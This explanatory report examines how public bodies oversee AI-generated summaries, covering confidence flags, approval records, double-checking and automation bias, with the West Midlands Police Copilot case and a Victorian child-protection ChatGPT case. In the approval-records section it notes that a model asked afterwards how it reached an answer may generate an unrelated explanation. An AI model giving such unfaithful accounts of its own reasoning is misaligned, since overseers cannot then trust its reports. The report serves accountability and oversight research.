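*Beyond accuracy* (Yorke, 2026) tested such a rule on GPT-4o, the model behind both asylum tools. The model sorted 1,200 questions to the Prime Minister into 21 policy topics under eight set-ups, which differed in details such as whether the prompt included examples or asked for reasoning. All eight were about equally accurate, matching human coders on 68% to 70% of questions. But a rule that flagged every output scoring below 0.99 flagged 0.9% of outputs under one set-up and 41.0% under another.

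In the default set-up, the rule flagged 36.0% of labels. The unflagged labels matched the human coding 83.6% of the time, compared with 69.6% for all labels, so the rule did flag weaker labels. But these figures imply that about a third of the labels that disagreed with the human coding would not have been reviewed. In the set-up that asked for step-by-step reasoning, the rule flagged only 0.9%, and the unflagged labels were hardly more accurate than the full set. A manager who changed a prompt to ask for reasoning could therefore remove nearly all review without changing the threshold.

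Yorke warns against concluding that reasoning makes models more confident. The score came from a single point in the output, and when the model reasoned first, that point could fall before the final answer. The experiment covered only one task and one model, and some of the human labels were debatable. No reviewers took part, so it can't show how many errors they would have caught. It does establish that a threshold has no fixed meaning, so a public body has to test it on its own material, and again whenever someone changes the prompt or the model.

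Instead of relying on a single score, software can compare repeated outputs. If a tool writes "October" in four summaries and "November" in a fifth, the software can flag the month. *SpanUQ* (2026) tested a method of this kind by having people check 2,000 short passages from a model's answers against outside sources. They judged 78% of the 291 high-uncertainty passages to be wrong, but also 9% of the low-uncertainty passages, where the model had repeated the same false claim every time. If "low-uncertainty" covers all the other passages, those repeated errors made up about two-fifths of all the errors found. Similarly, in Yorke's results, there were 191 questions on which all eight set-ups agreed on a label that the human coders had not chosen.

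A simple example shows what this means for a caseworker. Suppose a tool writes 100 summaries, of which 10 are wrong, and flags 20.

| | Wrong | Right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 6 | 14 | 20 |
| Not flagged | 4 | 76 | 80 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The flag is informative, since 30% of flagged summaries are wrong, compared with 5% of the others. But if staff treat unflagged summaries as cleared, the four wrong ones among those 80 pass unchecked. If reviewers spot every error in the flagged summaries, those four are the only errors that get through. Whether the flag helps then depends on what staff would have done without it. It reduces the errors that get through from ten to four if nobody would have checked anything, but doubles them from two to four if staff would have checked all 100 summaries and caught eight of the ten errors.

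### How flags change what people check

*On the Benefits of Confidence Visualization in Speech Recognition* (Vertanen and Kristensson, 2008) measured this effect directly. Sixteen people dictated short paragraphs and then clicked on the errors in the text, with and without red underlining of words to which the software gave low confidence scores. Underlining raised the share of low-confidence errors they found from 81% to 92%. The share of other errors they found, which were never underlined, fell from 82% to 71%, though with so few participants this drop could be chance (p = .085). Overall, they found 84% of errors with underlining and 81% without, which was not a significant difference.

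If those rates applied to the 100 summaries, reviewers would catch about 8.4 of the 10 wrong ones with flags and 8.1 without. This is only an illustration, because reading a summary is a different task from proofreading one's own dictation, but it shows how a flag can work and still barely change the number of wrong summaries caught.

Speech recognition has improved greatly since then, but its confidence scores still identify errors poorly. *Evaluating ASR Confidence Scores for Automated Error Detection in User-Assisted Correction Interfaces* (Kuhn, Kersken and Zimmermann, 2025) analysed nine transcription systems and found that flags based on the scores missed about half the errors, and that about half the flagged words were correct. These results used the best threshold for each transcript, which nobody could know in advance. Words that a system had left out had no score, so the flags could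 not reveal omissions. When 36 people corrected live transcripts, they removed about half the errors, whether or not flagged words were highlighted.

More detailed flags can also discourage checking. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with AI answers that were right half the time. Each person saw either no uncertainty information, one score for the whole answer, shading on individual words, or a diagram with a score for each step of the argument.

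People who saw shaded words agreed with the AI more often than those who saw no uncertainty information (73% compared with 67%). Those who saw the diagram opened the links provided on 32% of questions, compared with 56% for those who saw no uncertainty information, and also searched the web less. The paper gives lower click rates for the diagram group in a second analysis, so the direction of this result is more certain than its size. None of the displays made people's answers significantly more accurate. The researchers suggest that the diagram let people judge reliability without leaving the page. That explanation is worrying for casework, because a caseworker who feels she has already assessed the summary has less reason to open the transcript.

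These participants were members of the public answering questions outside their expertise, whereas Ruth knows her subject. But professionals don't always benefit from flags either. In *QE4PE* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025), 24 professional translators corrected machine translations with different kinds of highlighting or none. No kind made them consistently faster, and even highlights based on where other professionals had made corrections had only modestly different effects from automatic ones. Better error detection alone may therefore not make flags useful.

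Highlights that point to evidence are more promising. In *HoT* (2025), 63 students checked AI answers to arithmetic and reading questions and worked faster when the text highlighted the facts the answer relied on. Page references in an asylum summary would help Ruth in the same way, because they show her where to look rather than how much to doubt the summary.

### How a flag gets lost

Many flags exist only on a screen. The word-level display that Villavicencio and colleagues tested shaded uncertain words red and showed a word's exact figure when the reader hovered over it. If Ruth copied a sentence from this display into her decision letter as plain text, the shading and the figure would be lost, and the sentence would look as certain as the rest of her letter.

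Written caveats last longer, but they can disappear too. Ruth might copy the sentence about the detention and leave out the next one, "Month uncertain, see page 31". A drafting tool might merge the two sentences and drop the caveat. Or her team might export the summary to a council whose case system has no field for comments. These are all ordinary office tasks, but there seems to be no study of how often caveats are lost this way in casework.

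A label that is part of the text would protect Yusuf better:

"This summary is AI-generated. Ruth checked the detention dates against the transcript on 12 May. Nobody has checked for omissions. The month of the second detention is uncertain (see page 31)."

The next reader can see from "AI-generated" where the text came from, and can ask the named reviewer about it. Naming the transcript and the dates makes clear that Ruth did not check the audio or every detail.

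The most useful label may be "unchecked", if the system adds it automatically and removes it only when someone records a check. A missing flag would then no longer look like clearance. In the example of the 100 summaries, the 80 without a flag, including the four that are wrong, would all arrive correctly marked "unchecked".

The label also has to stay attached to each statement. If it appears only on the summary's first page, it will be lost when someone copies a sentence into a letter. A case system could attach the label to every passage and paste it with the text, or link the letter back to the summary. Public bodies would need to test whether staff keep such labels or delete them to tidy the page.

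### How police grade intelligence

Police forces have long had to pass on information of uncertain quality. The College of Policing's *Completing an intelligence report* sets out a standard method, called 3×5×2, in which officers grade the source separately from the information. The source is graded 1 (reliable), 2 (untested) or 3 (not reliable). The information is graded A if the source knows it directly, B if the source knows it indirectly but separate intelligence corroborates it, C if someone else told the source, D if there is no way to assess it, and E if the officer suspects it is false. The "2" refers to two handling codes, which determine whether the recipient must follow conditions when using the information.

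Rating the source separately from the information matters because a reliable person can repeat a false rumour and an unreliable one can accurately describe what he saw. A single score of "medium confidence" would not show the reader whether the doubt is about the source or the information.

AI-generated source material has the same two aspects. One is the tool's record. For example, Home Office specialists failed 22% of sampled asylum summaries at first review. The other is the status of a particular statement, which Ruth may have confirmed on page 31 or not looked at. Ruth may have confirmed a date in a poor tool's summary, and even a good tool can produce a false line about a protest march. Police grading also covers sources that aren't people, such as CCTV, and lists doubts about technical equipment as a reason to grade a source as not reliable.

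Two of the College's other rules would transfer well. First, corroboration must come from a separate original source, so a summary and a draft letter that both give October would not corroborate each other if both came from the same transcript. Second, when staff remove details that could identify a source, they create a new report and cross-reference it to the original, which they store securely. Staff must also keep an audit trail of any amendments. A council that received Yusuf's summary under the second rule could trace it back to the transcript, or at least ask the Home Office to.

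Casework differs from police practice in one respect, because a caseworker needs to know that a machine wrote the summary. The main text of a police intelligence report must not reveal whether the source was human or technical, since that could expose an informant. The police guidance describes what officers should do but gives no evidence of how consistently they grade.

### When there are too many flags

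One objection to marking uncertainty is that people stop noticing the marks, and Kuhn and colleagues found some support for this. When they highlighted about 4% of the words in a transcript, participants' odds of changing a highlighted word were 2.64 times their odds of changing an unhighlighted one. When they highlighted 13% to 21%, the difference was no longer significant. Of the sixteen participants who commented on the highlighting, ten called it irritating and seven said they had come to ignore it. In the example of the 100 summaries, 14 of the 20 flags are false alarms, and a busy caseworker could easily learn to dismiss the six correct ones too.

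Flagging less is only a partial answer. If the tool flagged its ten least certain summaries and four of those were wrong, 40% of the flags would be justified instead of 30%, but six wrong summaries would go unflagged instead of four. A public body that cuts flags to keep staff attentive therefore also needs to check a random sample of unflagged material to find out what the tool is missing.

A better reply is that some flags make more work for the reader than others. If every doubtful word is shaded, Ruth has to investigate each one without knowing why it was marked. "Month uncertain, see page 31" gives her a reason and a place to look, and Daniel would write it only where he thought the doubt could affect the case. She doesn't need to act on an "unchecked" label until she wants to rely on the statement. The objection is strong against automatic highlighting, which Kuhn and colleagues tested,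 and weaker against a few specific notes from people who know the case. It could still apply to the "unchecked" label if staff never had time to check anything, because the label would be on every page and become as easy to ignore as the standing notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes.

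## What an approval attests

The "unchecked" label comes off when somebody records a check, so the label is only as reliable as that record. If the case system has a single "approve" button, Ruth can remove the label from every line of the summary without opening the transcript.

### Four things a signature can mean

When Ruth approves a summary, she may mean that she read it, checked it against the source, agrees with it, or authorises its use.

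The least an approval can attest is that someone read the text. Reading is enough to catch the word "fishfingers" in an account of parents fighting, but not a plausible error such as the protest march.

Saying that Ruth checked the summary against the transcript means little without the scope of the check. She may have compared three dates or all 15 statements, and she may or may not have looked for omissions. Even a complete check establishes only that the summary matches the transcript, not that the interpreter interpreted Yusuf's answers correctly.

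Agreement is a judgement that can be about different things. Ruth could agree that the summary is a fair account of the interview while disbelieving much of what Yusuf said. She could also agree with a draft refusal letter because she thinks the outcome is right, even though one of its factual claims is false.

Authorising use is an exercise of power, and Ruth's team leader can do it without reading the summary because she told him it was ready. That is not necessarily negligent, since large organisations depend on people signing work that others have checked. The practice fails when nobody has checked the work and each person assumes that someone else's signature means it was checked.

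Official wording often groups separate acts together. According to Luck, in *Police officers at risk of accidentally committing misconduct by using AI inappropriately*, judicial advice requires a human to have "reviewed, verified and approved" every AI output. A form with one box would record those three acts as one.

Suppose that pressing the button always authorises use, and that checking a summary requires reading it. Ruth may have approved a summary without reading it, after reading it but not checking it, or after reading and checking it, and in each case she may or may not agree with it. All six combinations result in the same entry, "Approved, Ruth, 12 May", so a manager with 400 such entries can't tell how many of the summaries his team checked, if any.

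The next reader has to guess what "approved" meant, and will probably assume the check was thorough. Ruth may have meant only that the summary was good enough to file, but the official who defends her decision at Yusuf's appeal assumes that somebody compared the October date with the transcript.

Four separate boxes would be better than one button, but a reviewer in a hurry can tick four boxes as easily as one. The record also needs evidence that doesn't depend on the reviewer's own account.

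### What a useful approval record holds

Here is what a fuller record might contain for Yusuf's summary.

| The record holds | Ruth's entry | What it lets a later reader find out |
|---|---|---|
| Tool and version | Asylum Case Summarisation, with the model and prompt in use that day | Whether other files may have the same fault |
| Original output | The full summary, including the protest march | What the tool wrote before anyone changed it |
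| Edits | Deleted the protest march; added "Month uncertain, see page 31" | Who introduced, changed or removed a statement |
| Sources opened | Transcript, pages 29 to 33; audio not opened | Which checks could have taken place |
| Scope | Detention dates checked; omissions not checked | What Ruth is vouching for |
| Name and time | Ruth, 12 May, 14:20 | Whom to ask, and what she could have known by then |

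If Yusuf's lawyer later asks why the decision ignored his broken wrist, the department can find most of the answer in this record. The hospital visit is on page 38, which Ruth never opened, and she stated that she had not looked for omissions. If she had recorded only "approved", the department would have to ask her what she remembers of one file among hundreds.

An AI tool's original output is easy to discard once a corrected version seems to replace it. Without the original, nobody can tell whether the tool or the caseworker introduced an error. But a false line about suicidal thoughts could do harm if it stayed where colleagues might read it. A public body could keep original outputs in an audit log outside the working file, with access limited to people investigating a complaint or testing the tool.

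Thorne, in *Why police have been told to pause their use of AI*, lists questions that a defence lawyer might ask about AI-assisted evidence. Most match the table: whether anyone used AI, what it produced, whether someone checked every claim against the original evidence, and what people added or removed. He also asks what information the tool received. For a summary this is the transcript, but for a chatbot it is whatever the officer typed, so a record of a chatbot's output needs to include the prompt. Asking the model later how it reached its answer can't replace that record because, as Thorne points out, the model may generate an explanation unrelated to how it produced the answer.

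Software could fill in every row except the scope, so the record need not take Ruth long. The log of opened sources is weaker evidence than it looks, because it can only disprove a claim to have checked them. If Ruth had a 50-page transcript open for 40 seconds, she didn't read it, but if she had it open for an hour, she may have read it or been doing something else. Once staff know that managers look at the log, some will also open documents just to have them logged.

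### The match that never took place

In autumn 2025 West Midlands Police were assessing the risk from the crowd at Aston Villa's home match on 6 November against Maccabi Tel Aviv, an Israeli football club. Although they weren't deciding one person's case, the material passed through the same steps as in casework. Somebody searched, somebody compiled, somebody senior approved, and another public body, Birmingham City Council's safety advisory group, relied on the result. The group brings together the council, the police and others to advise on safety at matches.

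The fullest account of the events is in *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026), a letter of 14 January 2026 from the then Chief Inspector of Constabulary to the Home Secretary. Cooke called his views preliminary. Three command roles matter in his account: a gold commander sets the strategy for an operation, a silver commander plans how to carry it out, and bronze commanders run parts of it, such as intelligence.

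On 1 October an officer from the force spoke by video to Dutch commanders who had policed Maccabi's match against Ajax in Amsterdam in November 2024, where there had been serious disorder. Nobody recorded the meeting. The officer took notes by hand, turned them into an email and threw the notes away. Accounts of what the Dutch commanders said now differ.

On 7 October the silver commander briefed the advisory group orally. Cooke found nothing materially inaccurate in that briefing. Two days later the group's chair asked for a clearer rationale for banning away fans, and on 10 October the gold commander replied with a letter that contained inaccurate statements about Amsterdam. On 16 October other officers gave a second oral briefing and did not repeat those statements. The group backed a ban that day, and its chair advised Aston Villa to give Maccabi's supporters no tickets.

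Faced with heavy public criticism, the chair asked the police to set out the information behind their risk assessment so that the group could reconsider the question. The silver commander then prepared a written report for a meeting on 24 October, apparently with approval from the most senior level of the force. The report described Maccabi's most recent match in the UK as a game against West Ham on 9 November 2023.

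There was no such game. One interviewee told the inspectors that the statement came from a search with Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, and called it "an AI hallucination".

Cooke listed eight inaccuracies in the report, the first of which was the match. The report said 5,000 Dutch officers were deployed in Amsterdam. The Dutch commanders told inspectors that they had deployed 1,200 and had mentioned 5,000 in connection with a different match, in Paris. The report also said Maccabi fans threw members of the public into the river. According to the Dutch police, it was a Maccabi supporter who ended up in a canal, apparently thrown in by members of a pro-Palestinian group. West Midlands Police had official Dutch reports confirming this. The report turned one recorded assault on a taxi driver into "serious assaults" on drivers, and one officer's hearing loss into injuries to several officers.

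Cooke's letter links only the invented match to Copilot, so a reviewer who checked only the statements known to come from AI might have removed the match and left seven other errors in the report. Cooke also concluded that confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits existing beliefs, had influenced the force's assessment.

Several people could have caught the error about the match, and checking a list of West Ham's results would have taken a minute. The force had a dedicated intelligence structure whose job included validating such material, but not everything in the report had gone through it. The bronze commander for intelligence took no part in preparing the report. Cooke found that, as a result, the force did not properly validate all the material it relied on.

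That makes the senior approval hard to interpret. The approver could reasonably have assumed that the intelligence staff had checked the contents and that he was only authorising their use. If so, he relied on a check that nobody had fully carried out. A line reading "Validated by intelligence: no" would have alerted him, but nothing in Cooke's letter suggests that the approval included such a warning.

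### What the force could not explain afterwards

The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban*, published on 22 February 2026, describes the force's attempts to explain the source of its sentence about the match. On 1 December 2025 the chief constable, Craig Guildford, told the MPs that it resulted from "social media scraping" and denied that anyone had used an AI search. On 6 January he said that the force did not use AI and that the source was a Google search. He wrote to the MPs on 12 January, 80 days after the advisory group's meeting, to correct this and name Copilot as the source.

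The MPs concluded that Guildford had not intentionally misled them, because nobody had told him about the use of Copilot before he gave evidence in January. They had seen evidence that the use was unauthorised and that staff did not at first disclose it to him or to the assistant chief constable. But others in the force knew by 6 January, and the MPs criticised his "remarkable lack of professional curiosity". An approval record would have helped only if staff had filled it in honestly. If the force's systems didn't log Copilot searches automatically, an employee who used the tool without permission had a reason not to record it.

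The advisory group backed the ban on 16 October, eight days before it met to consider the report containing the invented football match, so the ban can't be attributed to that match. AI may still have played some part earlier. The Home Affairs Committee states that the letter of 10 October included questionable information about Amsterdam, some of it from an AI search, and that some of the force's key claims about the disorder there came from Copilot. This goes further than Cooke's letter and rests partly on confidential evidence, so outsiders can't tell which claims came from Copilot. Cooke says the inaccuracies in the 10 October letter would have been in the commanders' minds when they recommended the ban, even though the officers who spoke on 16 October did not repeat them.

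The MPs criticised the advisory group too. It had accepted the recommendation on so little evidence that it had to ask for more justification afterwards, which gave the force a chance to strengthen its case. Any approval that comes before the supporting material carries this risk, because the person who then compiles the material knows which answer it has to support.

The inspectorate published its final report in September 2026. Police Professional's *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate* (2026) reports that it repeats the finding about Copilot and makes 36 recommendations besides its call for a government review of event safety. It recommends that chief constables put robust quality assurance around AI-assisted intelligence and risk assessments, and that members of advisory groups declare where they have used AI. West Midlands Police say they have barred AI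 from similar intelligence work. A declaration is more useful than a ban to a body that receives such material, because a ban doesn't help it spot material from somebody who ignored the ban. Copilot was already unauthorised in 2025, according to the MPs' evidence.

The conduct investigation, which the Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC) began in January, is still open. The IOPC investigates serious complaints against the police in England and Wales. On 26 August, the IOPC (2026) said it was investigating Guildford, who had retired in January, along with three serving officers and a staff member. It saw indications that Guildford, one of the officers and the staff member may have committed gross misconduct, and that the other two officers may have committed misconduct. These are allegations, and notices of investigation do not necessarily lead to disciplinary proceedings.

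The update describes the 24 October report as having "underpinned" the ban. The report can't have underpinned the advice of 16 October, which came before it, but it may have supported the decision to keep the ban in place.

The allegations differ by role and roughly match the different things a signature can mean. The staff member allegedly took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings. The officer who led the compiling allegedly failed to ensure that the report was accurate. Guildford may have had oversight of the report and may have failed to ensure that it received enough scrutiny. Investigators have reviewed more than 600 pieces of evidence to assess who did what. A record made at the time could have shown some of this, but it couldn't settle how much scrutiny a chief constable should give a document that others have prepared.

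### A doll in a court report

In Victoria, Australia, a child protection worker used ChatGPT while drafting a report for the Children's Court about a young child whose parents were charged with sexual offences. The state's privacy regulator, the Office of the Victorian Information Commissioner, described the case in *Investigation into the use of ChatGPT by a Child Protection worker* (2024).

The most serious error concerned a doll. Child protection staff had received information that the father had used it for sexual purposes. The court report presented the doll as evidence that the parents gave the child age-appropriate toys, and counted this as a strength of their care. This played down the risk to the child in a document meant to help the court judge that risk. The commissioner found that the error did not change what the department or the court decided.

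The doll was real and the file did mention it, so the error was a distortion of meaning, not a fabrication. Checking only whether the file mentioned a doll would not have caught it. A supervisor or magistrate who read the court report without the file would have seen an ordinary sentence about toys. The worker was best placed to catch the error because they had the case notes and knew the family. Otherwise, a colleague would have had to compare the report with the notes, or a lawyer who knew the allegations would have had to notice it.

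The wording alone could also have made a reader suspicious. The commissioner noted that parts of the report used language and sentence structures that did not fit the training and guidelines of child protection staff. Odd phrasing is a reason to ask how somebody wrote a document, but it's a poor safeguard for the future because newer models write better and a worker can ask the model to follow a house style.

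The worker had also entered names and sensitive case details into ChatGPT, which sent them to OpenAI, outside the department's control. The commissioner found that the department had failed to take reasonable steps to keep personal information accurate and to protect it. The department had general policies on technology use, but no specific rules on generative AI and too little training. The problem probably extended beyond one report. A departmental review of a year's cases in the worker's unit found 100 with signs that someone may have used ChatGPT. Across the department, nearly 900 employees had visited the ChatGPT website in the second half of 2023, though the visits don't show what they used it for.

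The commissioner issued a compliance notice requiring the department to tell child protection staff not to use such tools, to block ChatGPT and a list of similar services by 5 November 2024, to scan regularly for new ones, and to report on how well the controls worked. The investigation ended before the blocks began, so it can't show whether staff stopped using chatbots or moved to their own phones.

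Blocking the websites is a sensible response to the leak of personal information, but it does less to prevent another sentence like the one about the doll. A secure tool that the department had bought and approved could write the same sentence, and a supervisor whose signature means only "I read it" would approve it.

### Whether a second signature helps

Having another person sign is an obvious remedy after a mistake like this, but its value depends on how independently that person works. Suppose each reviewer misses 40% of errors. If they work independently, both miss 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%, of errors. If the second relies entirely on the first, 40% still get through, and the public body pays for a second review that catches no additional errors.

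Most pairs would fall somewhere between. If the second reviewer trusts the first half the time and checks independently otherwise, 28% of errors pass.

Two reviewers who work separately can also miss the same errors, because some errors are harder for everyone to catch. Suppose each reviewer misses 10% of the easy errors and 70% of the hard ones, and half of the errors are of each kind. Each reviewer still misses 40% overall. But both miss 1% of the easy errors and 49% of the hard ones, so 25% of all errors pass, instead of the 16% that would pass if every error were equally hard. Omissions are the extreme case. If Ruth and a colleague both start from the summary and look up its statements in the transcript, neither is likely to notice that the summary omits the broken wrist, however independent they are.

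A second signature can let more errors through if each reviewer takes less care because of the other. If each misses 65% of errors as a result, 42% get past both, slightly more than one careful reviewer would miss alone.

Many hospitals require two nurses to check certain drugs before giving them. For *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (Westbrook, Li and colleagues, 2021), observers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses in a children's hospital. The rules required a double check for 3,563 of those doses, but only 36 (1%) got an independent one. For more than 92% of the 3,563, the first nurse shared information that could steer the second, for example by reading out the dose she had calculated.

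Where the rules required a double check, doses that got one were not significantly less likely to involve an error than doses that didn't. Where it was optional, errors were less common in doses that nurses chose to double-check. They may have taken more care over a check they had chosen to make, or more careful nurses may have been the ones who chose to make one, and the study can't distinguish between these explanations. The rule requiring two people led to almost no independent checking, and following it took 6.4 minutes each time. The study included only 36 independent checks, too few to judge whether they reduce errors.

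The wider evidence is no more decisive. Koyama, Maddox and colleagues (2020) reviewed 13 studies in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* and found too little good evidence to say that two checkers were better than one. Douglass, Elder and colleagues (2018) had more encouraging results in a small simulation with two planted errors, *A Randomized Controlled Trial on the Effect of a Double Check on the Detection of Medication Errors*. Every double-checking pair caught a wrong vial, compared with 54% of nurses checking alone. Only 33% of pairs caught a wrong dose, which took a calculation to notice, compared with 9% of nurses checking alone.

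Aviation is a closer parallel to AI tools because the two people are watching a machine. *Automation bias and errors: are crews better than individuals?* (Skitka, Mosier and colleagues, 2000) compared two-person crews with people working alone on a simulated flight task. The crews were as likely as people working alone to miss events that the automated aid failed to report, and to follow the aid when other instruments contradicted it.

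None of these people were reading interview summaries, so the percentages don't apply here, but the difference between a nominal and an independent check probably does. If Ruth's colleague receives the summary marked "Approved, Ruth", with her edits already in it, he is in the same position as a nurse who has just heard the dose read out. West Midlands Police had a similar problem when the silver commander's report repeated statements from the gold commander's letter. Under the police's own rules for grading intelligence, that repetition counts as corroboration only if the two documents have separate original sources.

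The colleague would check independently by reading the transcript first, listing the facts that could affect the decision, and only then opening the summary. At the pace of the Home Office pilot, one such check would use up the time that the summary tool saved on three cases. A department could find the time for this with a random sample, or with refusals that depend on a few disputed facts, but not with every summary. For the rest, a record that one person checked the dates and nobody looked for omissions is more useful to the next reader than a second approver's name.

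## Whether accountability reduces automation bias

Recording who approved a case lets a public body know whom to question if it goes wrong. Officials often hope that caseworkers will also check more carefully before approving if they expect to have to explain their decision. Psychologists have tested this idea since the 1990s, mostly on students performing simulated flight tasks. Accountability reduced errors in some experiments but not in others.

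### How automation bias works

Suppose Ruth reads the AI summary of what Yusuf said before she reads the transcript. She may stop there because the summary seems complete, and never reach the page that contradicts it. Or she may read that page but trust the summary more. Either way, she acts on the summary when better evidence is in the same folder.

Psychologists divide the resulting mistakes into two kinds. In an *error of commission*, a person follows a wrong output, as Ruth does if she writes in her decision that Yusuf marched in the protests. In an *error of omission*, a person misses something because the tool's output leaves it out, as Ruth does if she never considers the broken wrist. Both terms refer to the reviewer's mistakes, not the tool's, so Ruth makes no error if the summary leaves out the wrist but she finds it in the transcript.

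Skitka's *Automation*, a report for NASA, describes an experiment that measured both kinds. Eighty students each flew eight short simulated flights, keeping a target centred with a joystick while they watched gauges and a map. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and recommended what to do. The researchers told these students that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges were always right.

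The aid gave no prompt on six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, while students without it missed 0.18. On six other occasions, the aid gave a recommendation that contradicted the gauges or the map. All but one student followed at least one of these recommendations, and students followed 3.92 of the six on average.

The same students still did better overall with the aid, responding correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events compared with 83.7 without it. Removing the aid would have eliminated the bias but increased the total number of mistakes. The aid gave a prompt for 94% of events, but the students guessed about 81%. They made errors by following the aid even though they thought it was less reliable than it was, so a notice reminding Ruth that AI can make mistakes may only repeat what she already believes.

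### Other reasons to accept a wrong sentence

A reviewer can accept a false statement for reasons that have little to do with machines, such as confirmation bias. The chief inspector of constabulary saw this bias in West Midlands Police's risk assessment. If Ruth already suspects that Yusuf is changing his story, she may accept "October" without checking because it supports her suspicion. She would have accepted it from a colleague too, but she would have checked a line that helped Yusuf. With automation bias, she would accept either line because the tool produced it.

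Automation bias and confirmation bias can reinforce each other. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, point out that even trained evaluators may assume an AI model is competent because otherwise they wouldn't be paid to evaluate it. Each plausible sentence a reviewer reads then seems to confirm that assumption.

*Selective adherence* means following advice when it fits a stereotype about the person concerned and ignoring it when it doesn't. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, looked for this and for automation bias in three Dutch experiments. In the first, 605 members of the public saw a prediction of how well teachers would perform, along with evidence that contradicted it. Participants who believed the prediction came from an algorithm were no more inclined to follow it than those who believed it came from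 a human expert.

The second experiment, with 904 people, also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, and again it made no significant difference whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, found neither automation bias nor selective adherence. The researchers suggest that the childcare benefits scandal, in which Dutch authorities relied on an algorithm with discriminatory outcomes, made officials more alert to discrimination. That could be right, but civil servants differ from the public in other ways, and the experiment had no comparison group of officials who hadn't heard about the scandal.

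These results don't contradict Skitka's, because the studies made different comparisons. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc asked whether people defer to a machine more than to a human expert, while Skitka asked whether people with a machine miss things that people without one would notice. Ruth could treat an AI summary exactly as she would a colleague's and still overlook the broken wrist. Skitka's comparison is more useful to a public body deciding whether to introduce a summary tool.

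In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), the European Commission's Joint Research Centre had about 1,400 human resources and banking staff in Italy and Germany make hiring or lending decisions with AI recommendations. Some used an AI that discriminated, and others used one designed to be fair. Participants followed both equally often, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. In later interviews, participants described putting their company's interests ahead of fairness and said they wanted guidance on when to override the AI.

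One likely reason is that discrimination is hard to see in a single case. If a tool describes women's needs as milder than men's, as Google's Gemma did with care notes, a social worker reading one woman's summary can't see how the tool would have described a man with the same needs. Holding the social worker accountable for the summary doesn't provide that comparison, but the tool owner could make it by repeating the gender-swap test that Rickman ran on Gemma.

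### Experiments with accountability

*Accountability and automation bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) tested whether accountability reduces these errors. Students did a simulated flight task with an imperfect automated aid, and the researchers varied what the students were accountable for. Students who were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors. In his review of the field in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure* (2019), Wilkins notes that accountability reduced errors of both kinds.

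The researchers traced errors of omission to lapses in vigilance. Errors of commission occurred because some students had not taken the other instruments into account and some believed that the aid's judgement was better than their own. Expecting to be questioned gives people a reason to check, but they still need to know which source to believe when two disagree. Skitka's students knew that the gauges were always right, whereas Ruth's nearest equivalent is the transcript, which may contain the interpreter's mistakes.

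Whether accountability reduces automation bias also depends on what people are accountable for. If Ruth's manager asks only how many decisions she made this week, she is accountable mainly for working fast.

*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* reports another student experiment that supports the same conclusion. In a simulated combat task, 52 undergraduates picked out targets with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Those with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, unless the researchers had made them accountable.

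In *Automation Bias*, however, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found no significant effect when they made some professional pilots accountable for their performance on simulated flights in modern cockpits. When the researchers reanalysed the data, they found that pilots who said they felt accountable had checked the automation more, regardless of what the experimenters had told them. The same group had already reported in *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (1996) that people who felt accountable verified more and made fewer errors.

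The researchers found this correlation after the event, and careful pilots may be more likely both to check and to say they feel accountable. But the difference between the students and the pilots makes sense, because students have no stake in a simulated aircraft until somebody creates one, while pilots have spent years in a job where mistakes kill people. Ruth is closer to the pilots. She already knows that a bad refusal could send Yusuf back to the police who detained him, so another line in her guidance telling her she is accountable may add little.

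Felt accountability is also difficult to measure. Wilkins had 40 people play a resource-sharing game with an automated partner. He told half of them that he would interview them afterwards and the other half that nobody was collecting data. The groups differed significantly in how much they shared and in their scores, but not in how prepared they felt to justify their decisions. The instruction changed what people did without detectably changing how accountable they felt, whereas in the pilot study the feeling mattered and the instruction didn't. Wilkins had found only two earlier published studies of accountability in work with automation, which is very little evidence for a safeguard that public bodies rely on heavily.

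Psychologists know more about accountability between people. Wilkins summarises a 1999 review by Lerner and Tetlock, which concluded that accountability usually helps most when people learn about it before they decide and don't know what their audience thinks. People who learn about it afterwards already have a decision to defend, and those who know the audience's views can tell it what it wants to hear. If a quality assessor first contacts Ruth three weeks after her refusal letter went out, it is therefore too late to improve the letter, and Ruth may only produce a better defence of it.

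People normally give too much weight to the first information they receive, but Tetlock found in an early experiment that accountable people did so less. This is relevant to summaries because Ruth usually reads the summary first. If the finding carried over, expecting to justify her decision would make her more willing to change her mind based on page 38 of the transcript, but only if she read that far.

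### Accountability for outcomes and for process

Lerner and Tetlock also distinguished two kinds of accountability. Under *outcome accountability*, Ruth would have to answer for whether her decision was right. Under *process accountability*, she would have to answer for how she reached it, including which pages she read and what she did about the uncertain month.

Outcome accountability requires someone to find out whether a decision was right, which rarely happens in asylum work. For example, nobody in Britain will ever establish for certain whether police detained Yusuf in October or November. Appeals are the closest available measure, but they are biased. Refused claimants can appeal, but Yusuf has no reason to appeal if his claim is granted, so appeals don't reveal wrongly granted claims. Some people who should win never appeal, and others win on evidence that Ruth did not have. If her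 manager judged her by how many of her refusals were overturned, she could improve her record simply by refusing fewer people.

Outcome accountability can work well when people eventually learn the correct answer. *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* compared it with process accountability in a forecasting tournament, where participants eventually learned whether the events they had predicted took place. Forecasters accountable for outcomes became more accurate than those accountable for process. But process accountability made people better at sharing what they knew, which helped others who read their reasoning. Combining the two produced more accurate forecasts than process accountability alone, and better sharing than outcome accountability alone.

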